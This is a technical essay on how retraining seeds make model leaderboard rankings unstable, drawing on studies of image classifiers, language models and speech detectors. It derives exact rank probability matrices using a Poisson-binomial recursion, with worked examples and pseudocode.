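In their 2019 paper, Bouthillier and colleagues trained ten image-classification architectures, from the small LeNet of 1998 to networks with 201 layers, on six datasets. They trained each architecture ten times on each dataset, for 600 runs in all, with a new seed each time for the initial weights and the data order. To imitate a researcher who trains each architecture once, they picked one of its ten runs at random and ranked the architectures by score. They repeated this 1,000 times for each dataset.

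The ranking varied greatly from one draw to the next on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, but was much steadier on CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes. The winner was also unreliable on two other easy datasets, one of house numbers and one of handwritten characters. Bouthillier and colleagues plot these results but don't report how often rankings reversed. The 1,000 draws reuse the same ten runs of each architecture, so there are only 100 possible comparisons between any two architectures.

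Easy datasets may give unstable rankings because, as error rates fall, the gaps between models shrink faster than the noise. By Jordan's formula for two-class tasks, σ falls only with the square root of the error rate. Suppose one architecture makes 10% more mistakes than another on every dataset, and each test set has 10,000 items. At a 20% error rate, the gap is 2 points and σ is about 0.32 points, so comparing one run of each practically never puts them in the wrong order. At a 0.5% error rate, the gap and σ are both 0.05 points, and the order is wrong 24% of the time. The formula is only a rough guide for MNIST, which has ten classes.

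Poor tuning could also have caused the instability, so Bouthillier and colleagues ran the experiment in two ways. In one version, every architecture used settings that other researchers had chosen for one family, the ResNets. In the other, they tuned each architecture separately on each dataset, with an equal search budget. The scores of different architectures overlapped about as much in both versions. Some orderings were stable. For example, the larger of two VGG networks consistently beat the smaller one, although larger ResNets did not beat smaller ones.

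*NAS evaluation is frustratingly hard* reports that 26% of pairs among 32 architectures changed order between two seeds. The architectures came from a popular "search space", a set of building blocks from which a program assembles networks automatically. No architecture's accuracy changed by more than 0.39 points between seeds, but that is large relative to the differences between architectures. When the researchers trained 214 architectures from the same space, the standard deviation of their accuracies was only 0.23 points.

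The same paper also tests whether rankings change with a network's depth. The rankings of another 32 architectures at two depths had a Kendall correlation of 0.54, and some architectures moved by as many as 18 places. The paper presents this as evidence that depth affects the ranking. But changing only the seed gave an even lower correlation, 0.48, so retraining noise could explain all of the movement. An effect of depth would be detectable only if rankings agreed less across depths than across seeds at the same depth.

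### Language models trained on different data

In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) report the largest recent count of rank reversals. They compared 25 data recipes, each a collection of pretraining text and the choices made in filtering and mixing it. For each recipe, they took three language models with a billion parameters, pretrained with different seeds, and gave each one the same safety training with two further seeds. This made six models per recipe and 150 in total. They scored each model by the share of responses in which it failed to refuse a harmful request.

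Chang and colleagues ordered each pair of recipes by their six-model averages, then checked whether comparing just one model from each recipe gave the same order. The two orders disagreed in 23.4% of comparisons.

Their breakdown of the variance lets us check this number against the leaderboard formula from earlier. Differences between recipes account for 49% of the variance in scores, differences between pretraining runs of one recipe for 32%, and the seed of the safety training for 19%. So τ² is 49% of the variance and σ² is 51%, which makes σ/τ about 1.02, and arctan(1.02)/π is 25%. The ratio is also close to 1 when calculated from the spreads in percentage points. A single model's score has a standard error of 3.44 points as an estimate of its recipe's mean, and the recipe means have a standard deviation of 3.5 points.

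However, the 25% is the chance of contradicting the order of the true means, and Chang and colleagues compared single models with six-model averages. Each average includes the single model itself, which makes agreement easier. The expected rate for their comparison takes three steps:

1. A single model's score has a variance of 100 parts. A six-model average has 49 + 32/3 + 19/6, or about 63 parts, because the six models share three pretraining runs.
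2. The single model is one of the six, so its covariance with the average is also 63 parts. The correlation between the two is therefore √0.63, or 0.79.
3. Two normal variables with this correlation have differences of opposite sign in arccos(0.79)/π of cases, which is 21%.

The observed reversal rate of 23.4% lies between the two predictions. This comparison tests the formula only loosely, because the recipes' share of the variance is uncertain. The 95% interval for that share runs from 12% to 70%, and over that range the reversal rate given by the arctan formula falls from 39% to 18%.

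The six-model order is also an estimate. Assuming the same variance shares, it would put about 16% of pairs in the wrong order, compared with 25% for single models. Six models help less than six independent runs would, because each recipe has only three pretraining runs and pretraining contributes more noise than safety training does. A developer who repeated only the safety training, which is much cheaper, would underestimate σ by about 40%.

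Chang and colleagues also tested whether the seed determines the result. They repeated one pretraining run twice on their own hardware, with the same initial weights and data order as the original. They then correlated the models' failure rates item by item, correcting for the noise in each rate. The correlation was 0.985 between models that shared a pretraining run and 0.814 between models from different pretraining seeds. Between models from separate runs of the same seed, it was 0.844, much closer to the figure for different seeds.

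Sharing only the initial weights, or only the data order, made no detectable difference. Summers and Dinneen found that rounding differences alone can produce nearly the full variation in small classifiers. Their finding therefore seems to hold for billion-parameter language models too, although it does not hold for the image generator in the FID Lottery. This is indirect evidence about rankings, because two models can fail on different items and still have the same overall score.

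Comparisons of architectures have the same problem at this size. *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu, 2025) reports that different initial weights or a different data order can change benchmark accuracy by 2–4% for models with 1.3 billion parameters pretrained on 100 billion tokens, a common scale in academic research. When a new architecture scores 2% higher, the difference is therefore often noise.

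Some benchmarks can't separate models of this size. On the simplest questions that require combining two facts, all of Allen-Zhu's models did no better than guessing. When every model guesses, their means are equal and the ranking is random, however many questions the test has. Allen-Zhu instead compared architectures on artificial tasks that each isolate one skill, such as following a chain of links, and the differences were much clearer. Several of these differences were also clear in preliminary results from larger pretraining runs, with 1–8 billion parameters and 1–2 trillion tokens.

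### A 12% gain that became a loss

Lysikova, Borodin and colleagues (2026), in *Collapse, Not Invariance*, compared ordinary training of synthetic-speech detectors, which uses cross-entropy loss, with seven variations. They trained one detector with three seeds under each of the eight methods. The score was the equal error rate, averaged over five collections of recordings. The equal error rate is the error rate at the threshold where the share of fake recordings the detector misses equals the share of real recordings it flags as fake. Lower is better, and guessing gives 0.5.

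With the first seed, a variation called MSE had an error rate of 0.307, against 0.349 for cross-entropy. A paper based on that run alone could have reported a 12% improvement. With the second seed, MSE's error rate was 0.575, the worst of all 24 runs and worse than guessing. Its three-seed average of 0.418 implies about 0.37 for the third seed, also worse than cross-entropy.

MSE adds a term to cross-entropy that rewards the detector for representing two distorted versions of a recording in the same way, but the term has so little weight that Lysikova and colleagues treat MSE as practically a repeat of cross-entropy. If they are right, the true gap between the two methods is close to zero, and each should rank above the other about half the time.

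The close agreement between the three cross-entropy runs, with a standard deviation of only 0.002, is harder to explain. Lysikova and colleagues attribute it to luck, which did play a part, because the three runs differed much more on the individual collections, with standard deviations of 0.02 to 0.09, and the differences cancelled in the average. But if both methods had normally distributed scores with σ around 0.1, three runs would agree this closely less than once in a thousand tries. It is more plausible that most runs score within a fairly narrow range and a few score much worse. Four of the 24 runs did fail obviously, giving nearly the same output for every recording, although MSE's worst run was not among them.

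The ranking of all eight methods contains no detectable information either. The standard deviation across seeds, σ, is about 0.08 when pooled over the methods. If all eight were equally good, their three-seed averages would therefore have a standard deviation of about 0.05, and the actual figure is 0.03. No variation beat cross-entropy on all three seeds, and three variations lost to it on every seed.

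### Rankings that held

Yu, Yan and colleagues (2026) introduced ReScraper, a small language model that turns raw web pages into clean text for pretraining. To see how much the choice of seed mattered, they pretrained a 400-million-parameter model five times on text cleaned by ReScraper and five times on text cleaned by an earlier system, UltraX. They scored each model by its average accuracy over 22 tasks, scaled so that guessing gives 0 and perfect answers give 1.

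The ReScraper runs averaged 0.1539 with a standard deviation of 0.0039, and the UltraX runs averaged 0.1416 with a standard deviation of 0.0036. The worst ReScraper run (0.1483) beat the best UltraX run (0.1455), so comparing any one run of each would have given the same order. The means differ by about 3.3σ, and for that gap the normal formula gives a 1% probability that a single run of each would rank them in the wrong order.

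ReScraper's closest competitor at this size was FineWeb, a set of hand-written filtering rules, rather than UltraX. In single runs, FineWeb scored 0.1465, only 0.0069 below ReScraper. If that were the true gap and σ were the same, single runs would rank the two in the wrong order about 9% of the time. FineWeb led the next system by only 0.0005, so the order of those two is close to a coin flip. The order at the top is therefore less certain than the five-seed comparison suggests, although ReScraper also came first in single runs of models with 1.4 and 2.8 billion parameters.

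Some changes of order across sizes are too large to be luck. Another set of rules, RefinedWeb, scored lowest at 400 million parameters, 0.021 below FineWeb, but overtook FineWeb at both larger sizes. That 0.021 gap is more than five times σ, so the change probably reflects how the two sets of rules work at different scales. Yu and colleagues measured σ only at the smallest size, where one pretraining run took 26 GPU hours, compared with 740 at the largest.

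Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Pre-Pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior*, found an even more stable difference. Their method briefly trains a language model on artificial sequences, such as interleaved brackets, before training it on real text. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model under three seeds, with and without this first phase, and averaged its scores on ten benchmarks.

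| Seed | Without the extra phase | With it | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54.3 | 56.2 | +1.9 |
| 2 | 54.0 | 55.9 | +1.9 |
| 3 | 54.5 | 56.2 | +1.7 |

Pooling both versions gives a σ of about 0.2 points, so the gap is more than 8σ. Three seeds give only a rough estimate of σ, but even at the upper end of its 95% interval, about 0.6 points, comparing one run of each version would rank them in the wrong order only about 2% of the time.

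A gain of under 2 points was reliable here, whereas Allen-Zhu warns that gains of 2% are often noise. Averaging explains at least part of the difference. Without the extra phase, scores on one of the ten benchmarks, a set of science questions, ranged from 32.0 to 34.0 across the three seeds, but the ten-benchmark average varied by only half a point. Each score was also an average of six measurements taken during the second half of training, which further reduced the noise.

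The gains also varied less than the scores. For each seed, both versions started from the same random weights and saw the real text in the same order. Some of the luck may therefore have cancelled out, as in Thurstone's correlated case, but three pairs are too few to be sure.

Yamaguchi and colleagues repeated only the configuration with the largest gain at this size. They ran eleven other combinations of model size and training data once each, and three of these gave changes of +0.3, 0.0 and −0.5 points. If σ were the same for these combinations, single runs would misorder a true gap of 0.3 points about 16% of the time, so the signs of these small effects are much less certain.

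### The same runs can give stable and unstable rankings

Yamaguchi and colleagues also gave their six models a grammar test, which checks whether a model prefers the correct sentence in a pair. The extra phase changed the score by −0.3, +0.1 and +0.9 points for the three seeds. If we ignore the pairing by seed and compare every run with the extra phase to every run without it, the version with the lower mean scores higher in four of the nine comparisons on the grammar test and in none on the ten-benchmark average. Since the models are the same in both cases, the stability of a ranking must also depend on the test.

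The grammar scores were unstable even within a single run. For each of the twelve combinations of size and data, Yamaguchi and colleagues compared the effect at the end of training with the average effect over the second half of training. The two effects differed in sign in six of the twelve combinations on the grammar test, and in none on the benchmark average. This fits Heineman and colleagues' finding that noise between late checkpoints correlates with noise between seeds.

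The choice of score also affects what we can conclude about why the method works. Yamaguchi and colleagues attribute its benefit to better retrieval of earlier parts of a text, but their retrieval measure improved under only two of the three seeds. These runs therefore support the benefit much more strongly than the explanation. They base the explanation on consistent retrieval gains across many other configurations.

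*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* makes the same comparison more extensively, scoring four variants of one interpretability tool on 34 metrics under three seeds. The winner changed between seeds on 25 of the metrics, and on nine of those each seed produced a different winner.

Nine of the 34 metrics had a different winner for each of the three seeds, and nine had the same winner for all three. If winners were random, about 13 metrics would have three different winners and about two would have the same winner every time. The metrics overlap in what they measure, so they aren't 34 independent tests. Still, the counts suggest that some metrics detect real differences between the variants and many others detect none.

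The most stable metrics measure how accurately the tool reconstructs the network's internal activity. Four of these metrics rank the four variants in the same order under every seed. For reconstruction error, differences between variants account for 39% of the variance and differences between seeds for less than 1%. Fluctuations during training account for the rest.

The opposite extreme is a metric that checks whether one component of the tool is enough to recognise a concept. Differences between seeds make up 71% of its variance, and differences between variants only 5%. With three seeds per variant, we would expect seed noise alone to contribute about a third of 71%, or 24% of the variance, to the differences between variants' averages. The observed 5% is therefore no evidence that the variants differ on this metric.

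Keeping only the metrics that agree across seeds could stabilise the ranking, but a repeatable metric may not measure what matters to users. For example, the tool is meant to produce components that are easy to interpret, and accurate reconstruction does not guarantee this.

### How much does the ratio of gap to σ explain?

For pairs of models, we can compare the normal formula with the number of single-run comparisons in which the model with the worse average came out ahead. Counting every run of one model against every run of the other gives:

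| Comparison | Gap, in units of σ | Misordering by the formula | Misordered comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra training phase, ten benchmarks | 8.5 | under 0.1% | 0 of 9 |
| ReScraper and UltraX | 3.3 | 1% | 0 of 25 |
| MSE and cross-entropy | 0.7 | 31% | 3 of 9 |
| Extra training phase, grammar test | 0.2 | 44% | 4 of 9 |

The match is close, but the test is weak. The gaps and values of σ come from the same runs as the counts, so the table shows only that the formula describes these runs well, not that it would predict new ones. The comparisons in each row also share runs, so nine comparisons carry much less information than nine independent ones would.

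The architecture-search experiment allows a better test because one set of runs measures the noise and the other measures the total spread. The 32 retrained architectures changed by an average of 0.13 points. The average absolute difference between two draws from the same bell curve is 2σ/√π, so σ is about 0.115. The 214 architectures, trained once each, have a standard deviation of 0.23 points, which includes both real differences and noise. Removing the noise leaves τ = √(0.23² − 0.115²), or about 0.20 points. With these values, the leaderboard formula predicts that 23% of pairs will flip between two rounds of training, compared with an observed rate of 26%.

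Reversals were slightly more common than predicted both in this experiment (26% against 23%) and in the one by Chang and colleagues (23.4% against 21%). Chance could explain differences this small. Outliers are another possible reason in the architecture search, where the worst of the 214 architectures was 3.7 standard deviations below the mean and the best was only 2.3 above it. A few poor architectures increase τ without separating the rest, so most pairs are closer together than they would be under a bell curve with the same τ, and they reverse more often.

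The ratio is least informative when training occasionally fails, because the calculated misordering probability then depends heavily on whether one of the few runs was a rare failure. MSE's σ of 0.14 comes mostly from the one run that scored 0.575. Without that run, its σ would be about 0.05 and its average would be better than cross-entropy's, reversing their ranking.

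## How do you compute the probability of each rank from repeated runs?

For two models, the misordering probability is enough. For a leaderboard of ten, we may also want to know, for example, how often the model now in first place would come third or lower if every model were retrained. We can calculate such probabilities from repeated runs of each model, and for ten models a computer can do this exactly in less than a second.

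### The rank probability matrix

A *rank probability* is the chance that a given model has a given rank when a researcher trains every model once. The *rank probability matrix* lists these chances, with one row per model and one column per rank.

Every row of the matrix sums to one because a model takes exactly one place in each round of training, and every column sums to one because, if there are no ties, exactly one model takes each place. These sums are a useful check on a program. They also mean that with three models, four of the nine entries determine the other five. With m identical models, every entry would be 1/m. If retraining never changed the order, each row and each column would contain a single 1 and zeros elsewhere.

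In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) use the same name for a matrix that measures test-set noise. They kept the finished models fixed and redrew the test items, so the matrix can't show what retraining would do. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of 500 software-engineering tasks, two of 173 models tied for first place at 79.2%. They came first in 30.5% and 29.0% of the redraws, and the third-place model came first in 26.4%.

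Each redraw also contained only about 268 tasks, because the usual method of redrawing all 500 can fail when models are nearly tied. Scores on 268 tasks vary about 1.4 times as much as scores on 500, so if the leading models really differ slightly, the matrix makes their order look less certain than it would be on a new 500-task test.

### Exact enumeration

Suppose a researcher trains three models four times each and gets these scores:

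| Model | Scores of the four runs | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| A | 90.1, 90.3, 90.6, 91.8 | 90.70 |
| B | 90.0, 90.7, 90.9, 91.0 | 90.65 |
| C | 89.5, 90.2, 90.5, 90.8 | 90.25 |

The simplest way to get the matrix is to take one run of each model, rank the three scores, and repeat this for every combination of runs. With n runs of each of m models there are n^m combinations, so four runs of each of three models give 4³ = 64. If the models' runs are independent, all 64 are equally likely, and the share of combinations in which a model has a given rank is its probability of that rank.

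For example, the scores 90.3, 90.7 and 90.2 put B first, A second and C third. Counting all 64 combinations gives:

| Order | Combinations |
|---|---|
| B, A, C | 18 |
| A, B, C | 15 |
| B, C, A | 15 |
| A, C, B | 7 |
| C, A, B | 6 |
| C, B, A | 3 |

A comes first in the second and fourth of these orders, so in 15 + 7 = 22 combinations. Adding up the other places in the same way gives the rank probability matrix:

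| Model | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 22/64 (34%) | 24/64 (38%) | 18/64 (28%) |
| B | 33/64 (52%) | 18/64 (28%) | 13/64 (20%) |
| C | 9/64 (14%) | 22/64 (34%) | 33/64 (52%) |

A has the highest mean because of one run that scored 91.8, but B comes first most often. That run beats every run of B and C, so A comes first in all 16 combinations that include it. In the other 48, A comes first only six times. The size of a run's lead affects the mean but not the rank. If A's best run had scored 91.1 instead, the matrix would be the same, but A's mean would fall to 90.53, below B's. Which of the two models to choose depends on what the choice is for.

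A researcher who trained each model once would rank the models in the order of their means (A, B, C) in only 15 of 64 rounds, or 23%. This figure comes from the list of orders because the matrix alone does not determine it. Multiplying A's chance of first place by B's chance of second and C's chance of third gives 5%, which is far too low because the three events are not independent. If B is second and C is third, A must be first.

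The matrix gives average ranks of 1.69 for B, 1.94 for A and 2.38 for C. You can also compute these from pairwise comparisons, because a model's average rank is one plus the sum of each rival's probability of beating it. A beats B in 7 of 16 pairings and C beats B in 4 of 16, so B's average rank is 1 + 7/16 + 4/16, or about 1.69.

### A faster exact method

Enumerating every combination of runs soon becomes impractical as the number of models grows. Ten models with ten runs each have 10¹⁰ combinations, and a program that ranks a million combinations per second would need almost three hours. With twenty models, it would need about three million years.

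The faster method never lists the combinations. It takes one score at a time and asks how many rivals beat it, since a score that k rivals beat is in place k + 1. It doesn't matter which rivals they are. For each score of a model:

1. Find the share of each rival's runs that score higher. This is the chance that the rival beats this score.
2. Combine these shares into the chance that no rival beats the score, that exactly one does, that exactly two do, and so on.
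3. Average the results over all the model's runs, which gives the model's row of the matrix.

The second step concerns a sum of independent yes-or-no events with unequal chances, and the distribution of such a sum is called the *Poisson binomial distribution*. The program can build it up one rival at a time. Suppose it already knows the chances for the rivals so far, and the next rival beats the score with chance s. Exactly k rivals are then ahead in one of two ways: k were ahead already and the new one is not, or k − 1 were ahead and the new one is too. So

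new q(k) = q(k) × (1 − s) + q(k − 1) × s,

where q(k) is the chance that exactly k of the rivals so far are ahead. At the start there are no rivals, so q(0) = 1.

Take A's score of 90.3. Three of B's four runs are higher, so after B the chances of zero and one rivals ahead are 1/4 and 3/4. Two of C's four runs are higher. The chance that neither rival is ahead becomes 1/4 × 2/4 = 2/16. The chance of exactly one is 3/4 × 2/4 + 1/4 × 2/4 = 8/16, and the chance of both is 3/4 × 2/4 = 6/16. Repeating this for A's other scores gives the whole row:

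| A's score | B's runs above it | C's runs above it | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90.1 | 3/4 | 3/4 | 1/16 | 6/16 | 9/16 |
| 90.3 | 3/4 | 2/4 | 2/16 | 8/16 | 6/16 |
| 90.6 | 3/4 | 1/4 | 3/16 | 10/16 | 3/16 |
| 91.8 | 0 | 0 | 16/16 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | | | 22/64 | 24/64 | 18/64 |

The last line matches the enumeration. The program has to apply the recursion to each of A's scores separately and average afterwards, because A's results against B and C are independent only once A's score is fixed. Otherwise, both results depend on the same run of A, and a run that beats B easily also tends to beat C. A beats B in 7 of 16 pairings and C in 10 of 16, so using the recursion only once with these overall chances gives their product, 27%, instead of the correct 34% chance of first place.

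In pseudocode, with m models:

```
for each model M:
    row = m zeros
    for each score x of M:
        q = [1, 0, ..., 0]            # m entries, numbered from 0
        for each rival R of M:
            s = share of R's scores that are above x
            for k = m-1 down to 1:
                q[k] = q[k]*(1-s) + q[k-1]*s
            q[0] = q[0]*(1-s)
        row = row + q / (number of M's runs)
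    output row
```

The inner loop runs downwards so that q[k−1] still has its old value when the program reads it. For ten models with ten runs each, the program makes 9,000 updates (100 scores × 9 rivals × 10 entries) and another 9,000 comparisons to find the shares. The result is exactly the same as ranking the models for all ten billion combinations of runs.

### Where the method comes from

The recursion is older than its use for ranking. *Fast Exact Inference for Recursive Cardinality Models* (2012) traces it back at least to Gail and colleagues in 1981, who wanted to compute the probability that exactly k elements of a set are on when each element has its own probability of being on.

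Database researchers applied the Poisson binomial recursion to rankings in the late 2000s. They wanted to know which records would rank highest when some might be wrong, for instance because of a false sensor reading. *Top-k Query Processing in Uncertain Databases*, by Chang, Soliman and Ilyas, combined ranking with *possible worlds*, where each world is one way the uncertain data could turn out. A combination of one run per model is a possible world in this sense. *Ranking Queries on Uncertain Data*, by Hua, Pei and colleagues (2008), used the recursion for records that may be either present or absent, such as panda sightings from unreliable sensors.

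A model with several runs is more complicated than a panda sighting, because exactly one of its runs occurs in each world. *Efficient Processing of Top-k Queries in Uncertain Databases with x-Relations* (Yi, Li and colleagues, 2008) gave the first method for such items whose running time does not grow exponentially. The method merges all of a rival's higher-scoring alternatives into a single event with their total probability, and leaves out the other alternatives of the item it is ranking. These total probabilities are the shares in the first step above.

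*Scalable Probabilistic Similarity Ranking in Uncertain Databases (Technical Report)* (Bernecker, Kriegel and colleagues, 2009) covers the problem closest to ranking models from repeated training runs. One example ranks suspects by their distance from a robbery when each suspect could have been in several places. The suspects are like models, their possible places are like runs, and their distances from the robbery are like scores.

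Bernecker and colleagues also made the calculation faster. If a program goes through all the scores from best to worst, only one model's share changes at each step. The program can remove that model's old share from the distribution by running the recursion backwards, then put in the new share. For ten models and ten runs, this would cut the 9,000 updates to about 2,000. The speedup matters for databases with many thousands of records, but hardly for a leaderboard. Running the recursion backwards can also magnify rounding errors, because it divides by 1 − s, which is small when most of a rival's runs are ahead.

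*A Unified Approach to Ranking in Probabilistic Databases* (Li, Saha and Deshpande, 2009) writes the same recursion as a product of polynomials. Each rival contributes a factor (1 − s) + sx, and the coefficient of xᵏ in the product is the chance that k rivals are ahead. For A's score of 90.3, the product is (1/4 + 3/4 x)(1/2 + 1/2 x) = 1/8 + 1/2 x + 3/8 x², whose coefficients are the same three chances as before. This form is easier to extend to ties and to runs that depend on each other.

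The database papers also turn rank probabilities into one final order, and reasonable rules for doing so can disagree badly. Li and colleagues compared the top 100 out of 100,000 records under five rules, using a distance that is 0 for identical lists and 1 for lists with nothing in common. The distance between ordering by average score and ordering by average rank was 0.80 on one dataset and 0.004 on another. The rules should usually disagree less about models, because every model gets a score in every round, whereas a record in these databases can be missing altogether. But they still disagree in the example with A, B and C, where average score puts A first and average rank puts B first.

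### Random sampling

Another option is to draw one run of each model at random, rank them, and repeat this many times. Bouthillier and colleagues did this with 1,000 draws per dataset in their 2019 paper. The share of draws in which a model takes a place estimates its rank probability p, with a standard error of

√(p(1 − p)/B),

where B is the usual symbol for the number of draws and has no connection with model B. The error is largest at p = 0.5, where it is 1.6 percentage points for 1,000 draws, 0.5 points for 10,000 and 0.16 points for 100,000. Bouthillier and colleagues had ten models with ten runs each, so the recursion could have given them the exact values for less computing time than the 1,000 draws.

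Small differences between entries of a sampled matrix may be sampling error. Xu and colleagues used 5,000 redraws, so the difference between 30.5% and 29.0% for the two tied leaders has a standard error of about 1.1 points and could easily be due to chance.

The formula breaks down when a model never takes a place in any of the draws, because it then gives an error of zero. In that case, the true probability is probably below 3/B, or 0.3% for 1,000 draws. Estimating a small probability with a small *relative* error also takes many draws. Hua and colleagues state a bound that doesn't depend on p, under which about 1,100 draws should give an estimate within 10% of the true value in at least 95% of cases. This can't be right for rare outcomes. If p is 1%, the outcome occurs about 11 times in 1,100 draws on average, and the count falls outside the range from 10 to 12 about two times in three.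 The standard version of the bound also divides by p, which raises the requirement to about 110,000 draws.

More draws reduce the error in the calculation, but not the error from having only four runs of each model, which is usually much larger.

Sampling is still useful because it works for any rule a program can carry out. Unlike the recursion, it can estimate the probability of a complete order, or of a model coming first on two benchmarks at once.

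### Ties

Accuracy on a finite test can take only certain values, so models sometimes tie. On a test of 500 items with σ = 1 point, two equally good models tie in about 6% of rounds. Rounding the scores before ranking them creates more ties, so it is better to rank the unrounded scores.

Some ways of handling ties produce a matrix whose columns, one for each rank, don't sum to one. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026), a study of how language models are tested on code, gives every tied model the better rank. Its three leading models have first-place probabilities of 0.57, 0.35 and 0.11, which sum to 1.03. *BrainWideBench* (2026), a benchmark for models of brain recordings, also treats models as tied when a statistical test can't separate them. If two models tie for second place there, the next one is fourth and no model is third. This makes sense when a rank means one plus the number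 of significantly better models, but the columns no longer sum to one.

Xu and colleagues split tied places equally. If two models tie for first, each gets half of first place and half of second, as if a coin toss had decided the order. Every row and column still sums to one. By the same rule, if h candidates are above the top-k cut-off and t are tied at it, each tied candidate has a (k − h)/t chance of finishing in the top k. *Representable but Unlearned* (2026) gives this formula for candidates ranked by their predicted activity in laboratory tests. For instance, if one model is first and three tie behind it, each of the three has a 2/3 chance of a place in the top three.

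When sampling, a program can get the equal split by breaking every tie at random. In the recursion, counting a tie as half a win, by adding half of the rival's tied runs to s, is exact when at most one rival can tie with a given score, but it can be wrong when several can. For example, if three models always tie, it gives each of them a 1/4 chance of first place, 1/2 of second and 1/4 of third, instead of 1/3 for each. The first column then sums to 3/4 instead of 1.

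An exact version has to track how many rivals are ahead and how many are tied. In the polynomial form, each rival contributes the factor l + ty + wx, where w, t and l are the shares of its runs that score higher than, the same as and lower than the run being ranked. When these factors are multiplied together, the coefficient of xᵃyᵇ is the probability that exactly a rivals are ahead and b are tied. The program splits that probability equally over places a + 1 to a + b + 1.

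### Unequal numbers of runs

Models often have different numbers of runs, since some cost more to train. The calculation barely changes, because each share is divided by the rival's own number of runs and each row is an average over the model's own runs. In an enumeration, the number of combinations is the product of the run counts, so the two named-entity systems that Reimers and Gurevych retrained 86 and 41 times have 3,526 combinations.

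A model with no randomness in its training has one run, and each of its shares is either 0 or 1. *Representable but Unlearned* counts such a model as one fitted object and does not copy its result ten times to match the ten runs of the others. Copying would leave the matrix unchanged, but it would suggest ten independent measurements where there is only one. If a model does have randomness in its training but has been trained only once, the calculation would treat its single score as if retraining could never change it, so its row would understate the uncertainty in its rank.

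Failed runs belong in the calculation if a researcher who trained the model only once could have had one. Leaving out a single run can change the matrix substantially. Without the run that scored 91.8, A would have three runs, there would be 48 combinations, and A's chance of first place would fall from 34% to 12.5%.

### Runs that share a seed or a data order

The calculation so far can pair any run of A with any run of B. If each round of training used the same seed or data order for all the models, their scores may rise and fall together from round to round. To compute rank probabilities for such rounds, one has to draw all the runs from a round together.

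Suppose the scores in the example come from four rounds, so that 90.1, 90.0 and 89.5 share a seed, and so do 90.3, 90.7 and 90.2, and so on. There are then only four combinations. A wins the first and last rounds, B wins the other two, and C is third every time:

| Model | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| B | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| C | 0% | 0% | 100% |

When the program mixed the rounds, C came third only 52% of the time. Both calculations use the same scores, so the difference comes entirely from how the program combined them. This is an extreme case because every model's scores rise from round to round, so their good and bad rounds match exactly.

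The paired matrix predicts what happens if the next researcher again trains all the models with a shared seed. If researchers will train the models separately, the unpaired matrix is appropriate, even though the existing runs share seeds.

Pairing also uses the data less efficiently. Four rounds can only give probabilities of 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100%. *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?* (2025) examined shared seeds in an economic simulation with learning agents. Using the same seeds for two alternatives gave a more precise estimate of their difference when their outcomes were positively correlated, and did no better than independent seeds when they weren't. So it makes sense to check for a positive correlation before pairing, which discards 60 of the 64 combinations.

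When models share only part of the randomness, the general rule is to draw the shared part once for all of them and the rest separately for each model. In each redraw, *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* picks one set of test problems for all the models, then picks attempts at those problems separately for each model. *ArtifactArena* (2026), in which objects designed by language models compete, plays two matches per seed with the sides swapped. When it redraws the seeds to estimate its uncertainty, it keeps each seed's two matches together because they took place under the same conditions.

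The recursion can also handle partial sharing. If A and B share a data order but C does not, the program fixes one data order at a time, so A and B each have one known score. It calculates the rank probabilities for that data order, then averages them over all data orders.

### Several datasets

With several datasets, you can compute more than one matrix, so you first have to decide what to rank. One approach is to make a matrix for each dataset and average them, which gives the probability of each rank on a dataset picked at random. Bouthillier and colleagues did the equivalent by pooling the rankings from all six of their datasets into one histogram per architecture.

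An average matrix mixes the effect of retraining with disagreement between datasets. Suppose a model always comes first on one dataset and third on another. The average matrix gives it a 50% chance of each rank, which looks like severe instability, although retraining never changes its rank on either dataset. In the pooled histograms of Bouthillier and colleagues, PreActResNet networks ranked better than the closely related ResNets, but the ResNets sometimes did better on CIFAR-10 alone and were about equal on CIFAR-100 alone. The matrix for each dataset is therefore worth reporting as well.

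Another approach is to average each model's scores over the datasets and rank the averages. If researchers tested each trained copy on every dataset, as they usually do with language models, the program should draw a copy and keep all of its scores. Drawing each dataset's score from a different copy would make the average look too stable if copies that do well on one dataset also tend to do well on others, and not stable enough if they tend to do worse on others. If researchers trained a new copy for each dataset, the program should draw each dataset's score separately.

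A third approach averages ranks instead of scores, which avoids adding up scores on different scales. *BrainWideBench* ranks the models in each recording session of each task, averages over the sessions, and then averages over the tasks. Every task therefore counts equally, however many sessions it has. But an average rank can hide differences between models. In the example with two datasets, A and B both have an average rank of 2.

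### The rank of one run and the rank of an average

The rank probability matrix describes a comparison with one run per model. If a researcher trains each model k times and ranks the averages, the rank probabilities are different. An average of k independent runs has a standard deviation of σ/√k, so the ranking is more stable.

For averages of two runs, one can draw two runs of each model, allowing the same run to come up twice, and rank the three averages. The example has 16 possible draws per model and 4,096 combinations. With ties split equally, the chances of first place are:

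| Model | One run | Average of two runs |
|---|---|---|
| A | 34% | 48% |
| B | 52% | 43% |
| C | 14% | 9% |

A is now first more often than B. The run that scored 91.8 appears in a quarter of single draws but in 7 of the 16 possible pairs, and its score is so far ahead that a pair containing it nearly always ranks first. Averaging makes the size of a lead affect the ranking, which moves the ranking towards the order of the means.

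Drawing with repetition imitates new training runs. Without repetition, drawing four runs from a model's four would give the same four every time, so the averages would never vary and the order would appear to be A, B, C in 100% of rounds. The faster method also works for averages. A program lists the possible averages of k runs, treats each as a score weighted by its probability, and applies the recursion. With ten runs and k = 3, each model has at most 220 different averages.

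Runs of one model can also share part of their training. For example, Chang, Kuo and colleagues safety-trained each pretrained model twice, with a different seed each time. To predict the average of two runs that were pretrained separately, the program has to first draw a pretraining run for each, then draw the safety seeds.

The ranking changes again if you summarize several runs in other ways. If each model is ranked by the best of four runs, drawn in the same way, A has at least a 68% chance of first place, because its four draws include its best run 68% of the time. Similarly, Dufour and colleagues found that the trained copy of their image generator with the best average FID over its ten sets of images was not the copy with the best single score.

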